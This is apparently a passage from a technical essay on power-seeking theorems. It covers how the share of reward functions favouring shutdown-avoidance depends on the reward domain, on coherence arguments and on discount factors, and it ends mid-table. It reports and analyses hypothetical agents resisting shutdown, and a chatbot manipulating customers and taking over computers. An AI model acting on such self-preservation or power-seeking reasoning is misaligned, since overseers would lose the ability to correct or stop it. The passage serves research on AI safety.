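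We can work out how much this matters. Let the four rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and add them up without discounting. Going blank earns the blank screen's reward T times. Pressing B earns the "ready" reward once and the better digit's reward T − 1 times. A uniform reward falls below any level x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the probability that B is better equals the expected reward per step on the live side. The "ready" reward averages 1/2 and the better of two digits averages 2/3, so the probability is

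(1/2 + (T − 1) × 2/3)/T = 2/3 − 1/(6T)

This is 11/18, or 61%, at T = 3 and 43/66, or 65%, at T = 11. It approaches 2/3 as the episode gets longer but never passes it. Discounting would lower it further by giving the "ready" screen more of the total weight. The share over observation histories, by contrast, is already above 99.9% at T = 11.

Turner suggested that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans in an unknown environment, might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. The comparison is correct for goals drawn at random. But a random utility function over 10¹⁹⁶ histories has no pattern, so specifying one would take 10¹⁹⁶ separate numbers, which nobody could write down. The strong result therefore has little bearing on the goals people would actually give an agent, unless those goals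 also favour keeping options open.

Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that existing theorems that assume a discounted sum of rewards give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which was about a wide range of final goals. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees that end in outcomes, and allows any utility function over those outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney requires every permutation of a utility assignment to be as likely as the original, which is the probabilistic version of counting each member of an orbit equally.

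This removes the assumption about time, but someone still has to decide which paths through the tree end in the same outcome, and that decision replaces the choice of what reward is defined over. With 11 presses, the two-button game has 2,048 paths, which could end in 3, 1,025 or 2,048 different outcomes depending on how their ends are labeled. Tarsney's framework allows any of these labelings.

### The swap proof for action histories

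The tie over action histories doesn't depend on the distribution of utilities. It holds in every orbit, and Turner proved it with a relabelling that works in both directions.

Suppose a deterministic environment offers the same actions at every step, including A and B. The sequence of actions then determines the observations, and so the whole history. Let φ swap every history that begins with A for the one that begins with B and continues with the same actions. For histories of three actions, φ swaps AAB with BAB, and ABA with BBA.

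Suppose a utility function u gives 10 to AAB, 7 to BBA and less to every other history, so that A is the better first press. After relabelling by φ, BAB has 10 and ABA has 7, so B is better. The same happens for any u that strictly favours A, because its best history now starts with B and every history that now starts with A is worth less. Likewise, φ turns any utility function that favours B into one that favours A. Applying φ twice restores the original, so φ pairs each member of the orbit that favours A with one that favours B, and the two groups are the same size.

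The second half of this argument fails for utility functions over observation histories. Suppose a utility function makes B better because it assigns 10 to ready-0-1 and less to the other live histories. To make A better, φ would have to move four different values onto the blank side, which has only one observation history. The resulting function would value AAB and AAA differently although the agent sees the same thing in both, so it is a utility function over action histories but not over observation histories. Once we exclude such functions, many goals that favour B no longer have a counterpart favouring A to cancel them out.

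The proof also works at any later step, because φ can swap the continuations of two actions after any shared beginning. So no action at any step is optimal for more relabellings than any other. Turner said that optimal behaviour for a random utility function of this kind would look like "random twitching". The actions also tie when utility depends on both the agent's policy and its observations, since in a deterministic environment the policy determines which actions the agent takes.

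However, the proof depends on the modeling assumption that the agent can still act after it is shut down. In the two-button game, the buttons still work after the screen goes blank, and the utility function can assign different values to different sequences of presses made while the screen is blank. If the buttons jammed as soon as the screen went blank, only one action history would follow A and 2^(T−1) would follow B, the same counts as when utility depends only on observations.

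### When chance determines what the agent sees

Turner also expected no interesting tendency over action histories in environments with randomness, but he didn't prove this and said that what the theorems imply would depend on the details. A reader of the August analysis asked what happens if one action leads to three histories with probability 1/3 each and another leads to two histories with probability 1/2 each. Relabelling the histories can't turn an even split over three into an even split over two, and Turner agreed that the theorems don't cover such a case.

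The problem appears even with a single press. Suppose A always gives a blank screen, and B shows 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. There are three action histories, and B's value is the average over its two. If the three histories have values 10, 0 and 0, A is better only when it receives the 10, so B is better in two of the three relabellings. If the values are 10, 10 and 0, A is better whenever it receives a 10, which happens in two of the three. The two orbits favour different actions, so neither action is optimal for most reward functions in the sense the theorems require.

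Chance can even produce a slight preference for the blank screen. Suppose the game has a second press, which the agent chooses after seeing the result of the first, and no further randomness. After A, the agent picks the better of two histories. After B, it picks the better of two histories in each branch of the coin toss, so its expected utility is the average of the utilities of the two it picks. With independent uniform utilities between 0 and 1, both first presses have the same average value, 2/3. But averaging makes very high values rarer for B, so B is optimal with probability only 17/36, about 47%.

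### Reward for a state and an action together

Many reinforcement learning problems define reward over state-action pairs, for example when a robot loses reward for the energy each movement uses. This domain lies between states and action histories, because reward can depend on what the agent does at each moment but not on the order of its earlier actions.

Suppose the agent can end up in one of n absorbing states by staying on and in one absorbing state by being switched off. In each of them it still has m actions, all of which leave it where it is. To maximise average reward, it finds the best state–action pair it can reach and repeats that action forever. There are nm such pairs on one side and m on the other. With independent continuous rewards, staying on is optimal with probability

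nm/(nm + m) = n/(n + 1)

This is the same share as for reward over states. The proof by relabelling also works here, because we can swap the m pairs of the "off" state with the m pairs of any other absorbing state. Turner thought that reward over state–action pairs posed little difficulty in general, since we can convert such a problem into one with reward over states and then apply the existing theorems. One way is to add a state for each pair, which the agent passes through when it takes that action.

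Giving each absorbing state four actions instead of one does change POWER. With uniform rewards and a fully patient agent, the POWER of a single such state rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and that of a choice between two rises from 2/3 to 8/9, so the gap between them shrinks from about 0.17 to about 0.09. Staying on is optimal as often as before, but the agent gains less from it, because a switched-off agent can choose which of four actions to be rewarded for.

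As with action histories, the count depends heavily on whether an agent that is off still acts. If it has no distinguishable actions when off, the count is nm to one, and the share rises to nm/(nm + 1). With two other absorbing states and four actions in each, the share would be 8/9 instead of 2/3.

The share also changes if an agent that stays on must use some of its actions to move between states. Suppose the two-button game runs forever and reward is defined over pairs of a screen and the next press. On the blank screen, neither press moves the agent, so it can repeat either one. On the live screen, it can keep showing 0, keep showing 1, or alternate. With uniform rewards, B is average-optimal with probability 271/480, or about 56%, which is between the 2/3 for reward over screens and the 1/2 for reward over action histories.

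### States that record the past

Each of these examples starts from a fixed list of states. But a state can include a record of earlier actions, and reward over states can then express anything that reward over action histories can. In his post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes a commenter called ofer, who made this objection with the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The state diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and ofer concluded that every state then has the same POWER.

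The reason is symmetry. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their paper on optimal policies, proved that two states have equal POWER if some symmetry of the environment turns one into the other and the rewards of all states are independent and follow the same distribution. In a regular tree, such a symmetry exists between any two states at the same depth. States at different depths can have different POWER if the tree is finite, because fewer choices remain further along. But an agent choosing between two actions compares states at the same depth, so the tree's structure gives it no general reason to prefer either action.

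A partial record can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the two-button game with utility over final screens, the blank screen shows the last button pressed in small print that affects nothing else in the game. The blank screen now has two final versions. The live screen also has two, because its digit already shows the last press. The 2/3 majority for B therefore falls to 1/2.

Turner argues in the post that the theorems don't depend on subjective modelling choices of this kind, though he had once accepted that they do. Building an agent means deciding what it receives as input, such as camera images or game screens, and what its outputs do, such as sending numbers to motors. These decisions, together with how the environment works, determine the Markov decision process, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and latest action. Turner therefore treats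 the suggestion that the red ghost in Pac-Man is secretly 5 googolplex different "game over" states as a factual claim about the agent's input, and a false one. If it were true, the reward function could value each of those states differently, and optimal policies would tend to go straight for the ghost. Turner's website has a copy of the post under the title *MDPs are not subjective*.

A commenter named Adam replied that this only moves the subjective decision to the choice of input. Pac-Man could also be described with just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then offer no more options than going left. Adam suspected that descriptions this crude would perform too poorly, that descriptions including unread blogs would be too complex, and that the reasonable models in between mostly agree. Turner answered that the description needn't be unique.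 To predict what the agents people build will do, we can consider each input format people might use, along with the goals they would be likely to give an agent with that format, and apply the theorems to each. He found it plausible that the format would make little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown it.

Turner's argument answers the complaint that a modeller can get any result by redescribing a given agent, but it doesn't make the result robust across agents. Two agents could behave identically under every goal that concerns the game, yet the count over all their possible reward functions would differ if their inputs differed by one line of small text.

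The state can contain a record of past actions even if nobody deliberately adds one. As ofer pointed out, the argument requires only that we can work out the full sequence of past actions from the present state. Deterministic environments whose dynamics can be run backwards meet this requirement, except where two actions have the same effect. Turner noted in the August analysis that a fully observed environment with time-reversible dynamics is essentially the action-history case.

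"Reversible" has to mean that both the previous state and the action taken there can be determined from the present state. The pixel board doesn't qualify, although an agent can undo any flip by repeating it. Flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 produces the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image doesn't show which was flipped last. A description that gives the position and motion of every atom comes much closer, because an action usually leaves some physical trace. The tendency to preserve options may therefore be weakest when reward is defined over the most detailed description of the world.

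Full observation is also essential. Pressing a button behind the blank screen might warm a circuit slightly, so the complete physical state would contain a record of every press. If the agent's utility depends only on what the screen shows, this record doesn't change the count. There is still one observation history after A, and at T = 11 there are still 1,024 after B.

### The chatbot whose state is the whole conversation

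In the comments under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, ofer described to Turner a case closer to real AI systems, in which a chatbot works as a salesperson. Each episode is one conversation, and the state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer has closed the browser window, the state always contains a full record of its actions, and its POWER never depends on what it has said. Turner agreed and added that, as far as he could tell, no behaviour in this setting is useful for most goals.

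But ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot would still have reason to seek power. It might manipulate the customer, take control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner objected that the instrumental convergence thesis describes a pattern across many environments, and that anyone applying it to a particular environment has to show why it holds there. In the text-only model, nothing the chatbot writes can increase or reduce its ability to write more text. Greater capability wouldn't help either, since the theorems already assume an optimal agent. Turner suspected that ofer had switched to a different model, in which the chatbot can gain resources or people can shut it down. In that model the tree would no longer be regular, and POWER would reflect that.

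Ofer then explained that he meant the state to include the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, with the chatbot's messages appearing in it as if by magic. Turner gave the same answer. If each sequence of messages leads to its own state, the environment has the same structure as one where the agent writes a string into slot 1, then slot 2, and so on. Most reward functions over the slots can't favour taking over the world, because that description doesn't include a world. Since the two environments differ only in their labels, the same must be true of most reward functions over states that describe atoms.

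Part of this disagreement was about which goals to count. Ofer considered one goal, the total amount that the customer pays. If some message would lead to a takeover of most of the world's computers, and the takeover to enormous payments, an optimal chatbot would send that message or something at least as profitable. Turner didn't dispute that one goal could have this effect, but denied that most goals would. But ofer's standard was to weight each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, with simpler functions receiving more weight. Surely the instrumental convergence thesis can't stop applying to a complicated world just because we add a log that affects nothing else.

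Turner replied that real goals are structured. Suppose that most reward functions over the states of a model with no log favour avoiding shutdown. If we add the log and keep the same goals, each goal gives the same reward to two states that differ only in the log, so the same proportion of goals favours avoiding shutdown. The tendency disappears only if we replace these goals with ones that assign values at random to every combination of world and log. People rarely choose goals that way, so Turner still expected to find instrumental convergence in practice.

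He was less sure that a preference for simple goals would restore it. "Press A at the third step" is a simple goal, and equally simple goals exist for every other action and step. In a comment on the August analysis, he wrote that weighting by simplicity would change the numbers for action histories but not the overall conclusion. Ofer countered that goals that mention the log should be rare among simple goals, because the log is a tiny part of the world. Neither offered a way to measure this.

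They also disagreed about how realistic the log is. Ofer compared it to a security camera that films a robot, since the recording is part of the world and shows what the robot did. Turner pointed out that once the robot is destroyed, it can no longer affect the recording, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply, whereas the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. Ofer suggested imagining the robot shut in a box instead, where it can still move but can't influence anything outside. That restores the tie, but only for goals that depend on how the robot moves inside the box.

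In the two-button game, the probability that B is optimal depends on the mix of goals we might give the agent. Suppose the final screen includes a complete log of the presses. Suppose also that a proportion p of the goals ignore the log and depend only on whether the screen shows blank, 0 or 1, while the rest assign random values to every combination of screen and log. B is then optimal with probability 2p/3 + (1 − p)/2, or 1/2 + p/6. This is 65% if nine goals in ten ignore the log and about 52% if only one in ten does.

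## Why a reward over action histories can make any behaviour optimal

For any behaviour, some reward function over action histories makes it optimal. Giving such a reward function is called *rationalising* the behaviour. The construction is short and correct, and people have used it to argue that maximising utility implies nothing about how an agent will act. But it doesn't rule out a tendency to keep options open, because the theorems about that tendency concern proportions of reward functions, not individual ones.

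### The construction

Any deterministic policy, including one that uses the whole history so far to choose its next action, is optimal for some utility function over complete histories. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, whatever it observes, and no history is worth more than 1, so no other policy can do better.

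This proof does not depend on how the environment responds, so the same utility function makes the policy optimal in every environment with the same actions and observations, including stochastic ones. A policy that departs from the prescribed actions with probability p has expected utility 1 − p, so the prescribed policy is strictly better than any policy that acts differently in a situation that can arise.

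Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a construction of this kind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that a reward function for well-behaved AI must exist. They let H be the set of histories in which the agent avoids a list of safety problems, such as disabling its off-switch, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history was in H. They also warned that a learned reward model might lack the capacity to represent this function or need too much data to learn it.

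When an episode can end early, giving the agent 1 for each action a policy prescribes and 0 for any other can fail to make that policy optimal. The reward also has to depend on whether the agent's earlier actions followed the policy. Suppose a policy tells the agent to switch itself off at the first step but to keep working forever if it is still on, and rewards stop once it is off. If each prescribed action earns 1 regardless of earlier actions, switching off earns 1 in total. Refusing earns 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step if the agent then keeps working, for a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). That is 9 at γ = 0.9, and refusing is better whenever γ is above 1/2. A co-author of the paper by Leike and colleagues later pointed out this problem in a forum comment. If one wrong action forfeits all later reward, refusing earns nothing and the policy is optimal.

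### An agent that twitches and an agent that shuts itself down

Suppose a robot plays the two-button game for 11 presses, reading each press from a fixed list of random numbers. Its policy is deterministic, so the construction gives a reward of 1 to the listed sequence and 0 to the other 2,047.

If the robot tosses a fair coin before each press, this utility function no longer rationalises its behaviour, because tossing coins has an expected utility of 1/2,048 and pressing the listed buttons has a utility of 1. A randomising agent's expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies it might follow, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one. Randomising is optimal only if the agent values all of those policies equally. Once the robot has finished, an observer can still rationalise whatever sequence the coin produced.

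The utility function that rationalises twitching differs from one that values each twitch. Suppose the robot will break after ten steps unless it spends two of them on repairs, in which case it lasts for twenty. If its utility is the number of twitches, repairing gives it 18 instead of 10, so it has a reason to preserve itself. If its utility is 1 for twitching until it breaks and 0 for anything else, repairing gives it 0 instead of 1.

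The same difference appears with shutdown. Suppose an agent's policy is to press an off button at every step, but someone has secretly disconnected the button. An agent that values being off would look for another way to shut down, and might need tools or money for that. An agent with the rationalising utility function would keep pressing the button. Its policy is optimal in every environment because its utility doesn't depend on what its actions cause.

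### What each domain can make strictly optimal

If ties count as optimal, a reward function that gives every outcome the same reward makes every policy optimal, in every reward domain and at every discount factor. A more demanding test is whether some reward function makes a given behaviour strictly better than all others, and the answer depends on the reward domain.

Suppose an agent can move between two states or stay in either, and its policy is to move at every step. If reward depends only on the state, this policy is never strictly best. If one state has a higher reward, the agent does better by going there and staying, and if the rewards are equal, all policies tie. For example, with rewards of 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the worse state gets a discounted return of about 4.7 by alternating and 9 by moving once and staying.

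Reward over state–action pairs removes this limitation. The reward can be 1 for the action a policy prescribes in each state and 0 for every other action. An agent that first departs from the policy at step t loses γᵗ and can't recover it, because no step gives more than 1. This works for any *stationary* policy (one that uses only the current state) and every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Under average reward, a single departure doesn't change the average, so the policy is strictly better only than policies that depart from it a positive share of the time. A reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other gives the same results and also works when episodes can end early.

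Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward function exists for every stationary deterministic policy. They called the problem "rather trivial" if expressing a task only means making one desired policy optimal.

Even a reward over state–action pairs can't depend on earlier actions. Suppose an agent alternates between pressing buttons A and B, and its screen stays blank whatever it presses. If reward depends only on the screen and the current press, always pressing the button with the higher reward is at least as good as alternating. A reward over observation histories can't favour alternating either, because the agent sees the same blank screen whatever it does. Only a reward over action histories can make alternating strictly best, by giving 1 to the sequence A, B, A, B and so on, and 0 to every other sequence.

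| Reward defined over | Always moving between two states | Pressing A and B in turn on a blank screen | Do most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Never strictly best | Never strictly best | Yes |
| State–action pairs | Can be strictly best | Never strictly best | Yes |
| Observation histories | Can be strictly best | Never strictly best | Yes |
| Action histories | Can be strictly best | Can be strictly best | No |

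The last column repeats the results for the deterministic examples in which an agent can still act after shutdown.

### Some reward functions and most reward functions

Some reward functions can make shutdown optimal even when most make it suboptimal. For example, a reward over state–action pairs can make any stationary policy strictly optimal, including one that goes straight to the off state. But if the agent can instead settle in any of n other states with the same number of actions in each, staying on is optimal for n/(n + 1) of reward functions.

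When utility is defined over action histories, the power-seeking tendency disappears only because equal numbers of histories begin with each action. In the two-button game with three presses, there are eight action histories, each with its own rationalising utility function. These eight functions form an orbit in which four favour pressing A first and four favour pressing B first.

If the buttons jam once the screen goes blank, five histories remain, one after A and four after B. Each still has its own rationalising utility function, so reward over action histories can still make any available behaviour optimal. But B is now optimal for four of these five functions, so the tendency to keep options open returns.

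### What Markov rewards cannot express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, action and next state, or on some of these. Making one policy optimal is a weak requirement for such a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three stronger ones: making exactly a chosen set of policies optimal, ranking policies in a chosen order, and ranking trajectories of states and actions in a chosen order. For each, the paper proves that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

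In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller example, where an agent has two actions in each of two states and must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal and both pass through both states, then both actions must be optimal in each state. Any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, so the two policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too.

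A reward over action histories can express both tasks. In the grid, it is 1 for every history in which all the moves are the same and 0 for every history that contains a turn. A Markov reward can't do this because a move north gets the same reward whether the agent's previous move was north or east.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. Some sets failed in nearly all settings, and the fraction that passed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For some tasks, a suitable reward function exists in each of several environments, but no single one works in all of them.

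*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) gives a general condition for when a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies. As summarised in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), it can do so if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference". Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a discount factor, which may depend on that step.

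The policy of pressing A and B in turn violates this condition. The history AB follows the policy, so it has a utility of 1, while BA has a utility of 0. Adding an A to the front of each history reverses their ranking, because ABA follows the policy and AAB doesn't. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can turn a positive difference in utility into a negative one.

Skalse and Abate prefer to judge a reward function by how it ranks all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They proved that, by this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, an aversion to risk, or what an agent *could* do. Their example of the last kind is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, which an agent could obey without ever going back. This instruction makes keeping an option open a goal in itself, whereas the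 agents in the power-seeking theorems keep options open only because doing so brings more reward.

More expressive ways of specifying an objective can also be harder to optimise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. They include arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers, which the paper describes as generally intractable to optimise. None of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A behaviour may therefore be optimal for some utility function that nobody could use to train an agent.

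### Coherence arguments

The rationalising construction became prominent in a dispute about *coherence arguments*, which start from results such as the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. By that theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms include that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle. An agent with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. In an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a restaurant customer pays a cent for each of a series of pizza swaps that leads back to the original pizza.

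One argument that AI is dangerous builds on this. A very capable agent will notice and avoid such losses, so it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. An agent that behaves this way pursues goals. If it pursues them competently, it will protect itself and gather resources, which is dangerous if its goals conflict with ours.

In 2018 Rohin Shah challenged the claim that an expected utility maximiser pursues goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning as follows: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. The comment calls this argument technically sound but incomplete.

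The construction over action histories supplies the first premise, and the twitching robot illustrates the second. Shah added that in a deterministic world that the agent can predict perfectly, most of the axioms place no constraint on the agent, because they concern probabilities. The remaining requirement is that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. It would be strange if that alone implied that the agent will seize resources. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but considered this an empirical claim about people that needed its own argument.

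One of Leike's co-authors, the one who had noticed the problem with episodes that end early, objected that effectively random policies over histories would need look-up tables larger than the physical universe. Shah replied that the twitching robot is a counterexample. It needs only a random number generator connected to its motors, no matter how long the utility function that rationalises its behaviour is.

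#### Counting coherent preferences

Alexander Turner connected this dispute to the counting theorems with a short lemma about relabelling preferences. The lemma is that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences relabels its utility function in the same way. Suppose Pac-Man values the cherry at 10, the apple at 5 and death at 0. He then prefers a gamble with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of death, worth 6, to a certain apple. If the cherry and death are swapped throughout his preferences, he prefers a 60% chance of death and a 40% chance of the cherry to a certain apple, and his utility function now gives death 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0.

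The proof takes one line. A gamble L gives each outcome o with probability p(o). If a relabelling φ is applied to the outcomes of L, the expected value of a utility function u is Σ p(o)u(φ(o)). This is also the expected value, under the original L, of the relabelled utility function, which gives each outcome o the value u(φ(o)).

The same proportions therefore hold for coherent preferences as for utility functions. In the three-outcome game, survival is optimal for two-thirds of the coherent preferences in an orbit when the three values all differ. In the two-button game, with preferences over action histories, neither button is optimal for a majority, and Turner concluded that we can infer nothing about what the agent will do from its coherence in that domain. Whether coherence gives any reason to expect self-preservation thus depends on what the agent's preferences are about.

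Turner described coherence over outcomes as Bayesian evidence that an agent will prefer to stay alive. The lemma alone doesn't establish this, because it gives only the share of coherent preferences that favour survival if every relabelling is equally likely. To treat coherence as evidence, we would also need to know how often incoherent agents preserve themselves.

#### Preferences about the future and other preferences

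The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out that the pizza example assumes, without saying so, that the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. If the customer doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the same payments buy cheap entertainment and aren't a mistake. Byrnes argued that if an agent cares only about the state of the world in the distant future, the theorems do apply to its choices and instrumental convergence follows, but one has to show that the agent has such preferences.

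He expects both people and advanced AI systems to have some preferences about the future, though perhaps not only those. If an agent also has a preference about its own actions, that preference keeps it from resisting shutdown only as long as it outweighs what the agent could gain by staying on. Suppose an agent values each cup of coffee it makes at 1 and obeying an instruction to shut down at 5. It obeys if staying on would let it make three more cups, but refuses if it could make ten more.

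#### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) accepted that any behaviour could in principle be coherent but denied that this makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. And an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour, since coherence also depends on the preferences that produce the behaviour.

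Grace compared two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. A utility function over action histories could rank that sequence first. But if the program wants a better membership and more money, both it and its designers have a reason to change how it trades them off. It may also lose out to competitors that don't waste money.

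Grace suggested that such changes usually leave preferences close to where they started. A creature that doesn't mind whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one elaborate sequence of trades. It would also waste less, and so pursue its goals more forcefully. Grace offered these as plausible hypotheses and didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices about gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system without anything like preferences might have no such internal pressure.

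The pressure also works only on conflicts among an agent's existing preferences. As Grace acknowledged, a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent, so it has no obvious internal reason to change. The same is true of a robot whose only real preference is for one exact sequence of twitches. Grace considered such robots unlikely, because AI systems with anything like preferences would probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That is a prediction about which reward domain real systems will have, and it does not follow from any coherence theorem.

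## How the preference for open options grows with the discount factor

Even when reward is defined over states, an optimal agent's tendency to keep its options open depends on its discount factor, γ. Turner and colleagues analyzed this in the June 2020 version of *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. They assumed a deterministic environment and drew each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1. Under those assumptions, we can study how the probability that an action is optimal changes with γ.

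### When patience changes the best choice

Suppose an agent can stop and enter an absorbing state with a reward of 0.5, or continue through one transit state with a reward of 0.2 to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.8. If we multiply the discounted totals from the next step onwards by 1 − γ, so that the weights add up to 1, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.2(1 − γ) + 0.8γ. The two are equal at γ = 1/2, so stopping is optimal below that value and continuing is optimal above it. Turner and colleagues call such a change in the optimal policy, for a fixed reward function, an *optimal policy shift*.

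Their Theorem 10 shows that some reward function produces a shift at a state if and only if the agent there can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. This depends on which states lead to which. If all the available next states have the same successors, the agent's choice affects only its next reward, so taking the highest next reward is optimal at every γ. This happens in an environment where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step.

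The best choice can also shift back as γ increases. Suppose stopping gives 0.5 forever, while continuing leads through two transit states with rewards of 0.4 and 1 and then to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.4. A near-myopic agent stops because 0.5 is more than the first transit reward, and a very patient agent stops because 0.5 is more than the absorbing state's reward. For γ between about 0.21 and 0.79, the transit reward of 1 makes continuing optimal.

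### Blackwell optimality

The best choice may change several times as the discount factor approaches 1, but it eventually stops changing. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In the last example, stopping is Blackwell-optimal because it is optimal for every discount factor from 0.79 upwards.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines why every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. The values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it either equals zero everywhere or crosses zero only finitely many times. Because there are finitely many states and finitely many policies that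 use only the current state, there is a last crossing at some γ below 1, and the ranking of these policies in each state stays the same for all γ between that point and 1.

The discount factor at which the best choice last changes depends on the reward function. If stopping gives a reward of x forever, and continuing gives 0 once and then 1 forever, the agent should switch from stopping to continuing at γ = x. For x = 0.999, an agent with γ = 0.99 should still stop. Every reward function has a last change, but no γ below 1 is high enough to be past it for all reward functions.

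Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but a policy that maximises average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal, because average reward doesn't depend on what the agent collects in a finite time. Two policies can therefore tie on average reward even when one is better at every discount factor below 1. Such ties are a problem for the power-seeking theorems.

### What happens at γ = 0

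In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues say that *instrumental convergence* exists at a state if, at some discount factor, an optimal agent is more likely to move to one next state than to another. Corollary 16 shows that no instrumental convergence exists at γ = 0. As γ approaches 0, the agent moves to the next state with the highest reward. The next states' rewards all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest.

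The proof also shows how quickly later consequences lose their influence as γ falls. With rewards between 0 and 1, a better future can add at most γ/(1 − γ), the gain from getting 1 instead of 0 at every later step. The agent will therefore pass over the highest next reward only for an alternative within γ/(1 − γ) of it. At γ = 0.01, the two rewards must be within about 0.0101 of each other. If there are two next states and rewards are uniform, each is then optimal with a probability between about 49% and 51%, regardless of which states can be reached from them. At γ = 0.1, the limits widen to about 40% and 60%.

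More generally, Theorem 14 shows that instrumental convergence exists at a state, or somewhere downstream of it, if and only if the probability that some path from that state is optimal varies with γ. If next states are unequally likely at some γ, their probabilities must have changed as γ rose from 0, where they were equal. Conversely, if a path's probability of being optimal varies with γ, the choices along it cannot be evenly balanced at every γ. It follows that an environment without optimal policy shifts has no instrumental convergence (Corollary 15).

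Corollary 16 compares single next states, not groups of them. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or walk into any of four rooms. At γ = 0, each of the five next states is equally likely to be best, so no room has an advantage over "off". But a greedy robot still stays on with probability 4/5, because four of the five next states are rooms. Setting γ to 0 removes the influence of later options, but the number of immediate options still matters.

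More patience can even weaken the robot's preference for staying on. Suppose all four rooms lead to the same charging dock, where the robot then remains forever. With uniform rewards, staying on is optimal with probability 0.8 − 0.3γ, which falls from 80% towards 50% as γ rises. This is because a patient robot mainly compares staying at the dock forever with staying shut down forever, and gives little weight to the room it passes through.

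### Ten transit states and ninety-nine endings

The more worrying case for AI safety is the reverse, where survival gives the agent few options at first and many later. Suppose stopping leads directly to one absorbing state, while continuing leads through k transit states in a fixed order and then offers a choice of n absorbing states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Again count from the next step and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Stopping is worth its absorbing state's reward, U. If the transit states' rewards are t₁ to t_k, and M is the highest of the n final rewards, continuing is worth

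X = (1 − γ)(t₁ + γt₂ + … + γ^(k−1)t_k) + γ^k M

Since X is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, it lies between 0 and 1 itself. U is uniform and independent of X, so for any given X, the probability that U falls below it is X. The probability that continuing is optimal is therefore the average of X. The transit states carry a total weight of 1 − γ^k and average 1/2, while M carries γ^k and averages n/(n + 1). This gives

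(1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k n/(n + 1) = 1/2 + γ^k (n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

The formula is 1/2 plus γ^k times the advantage that the extra endings would give a fully patient agent. For 99 endings, that advantage is 0.49.

| γ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
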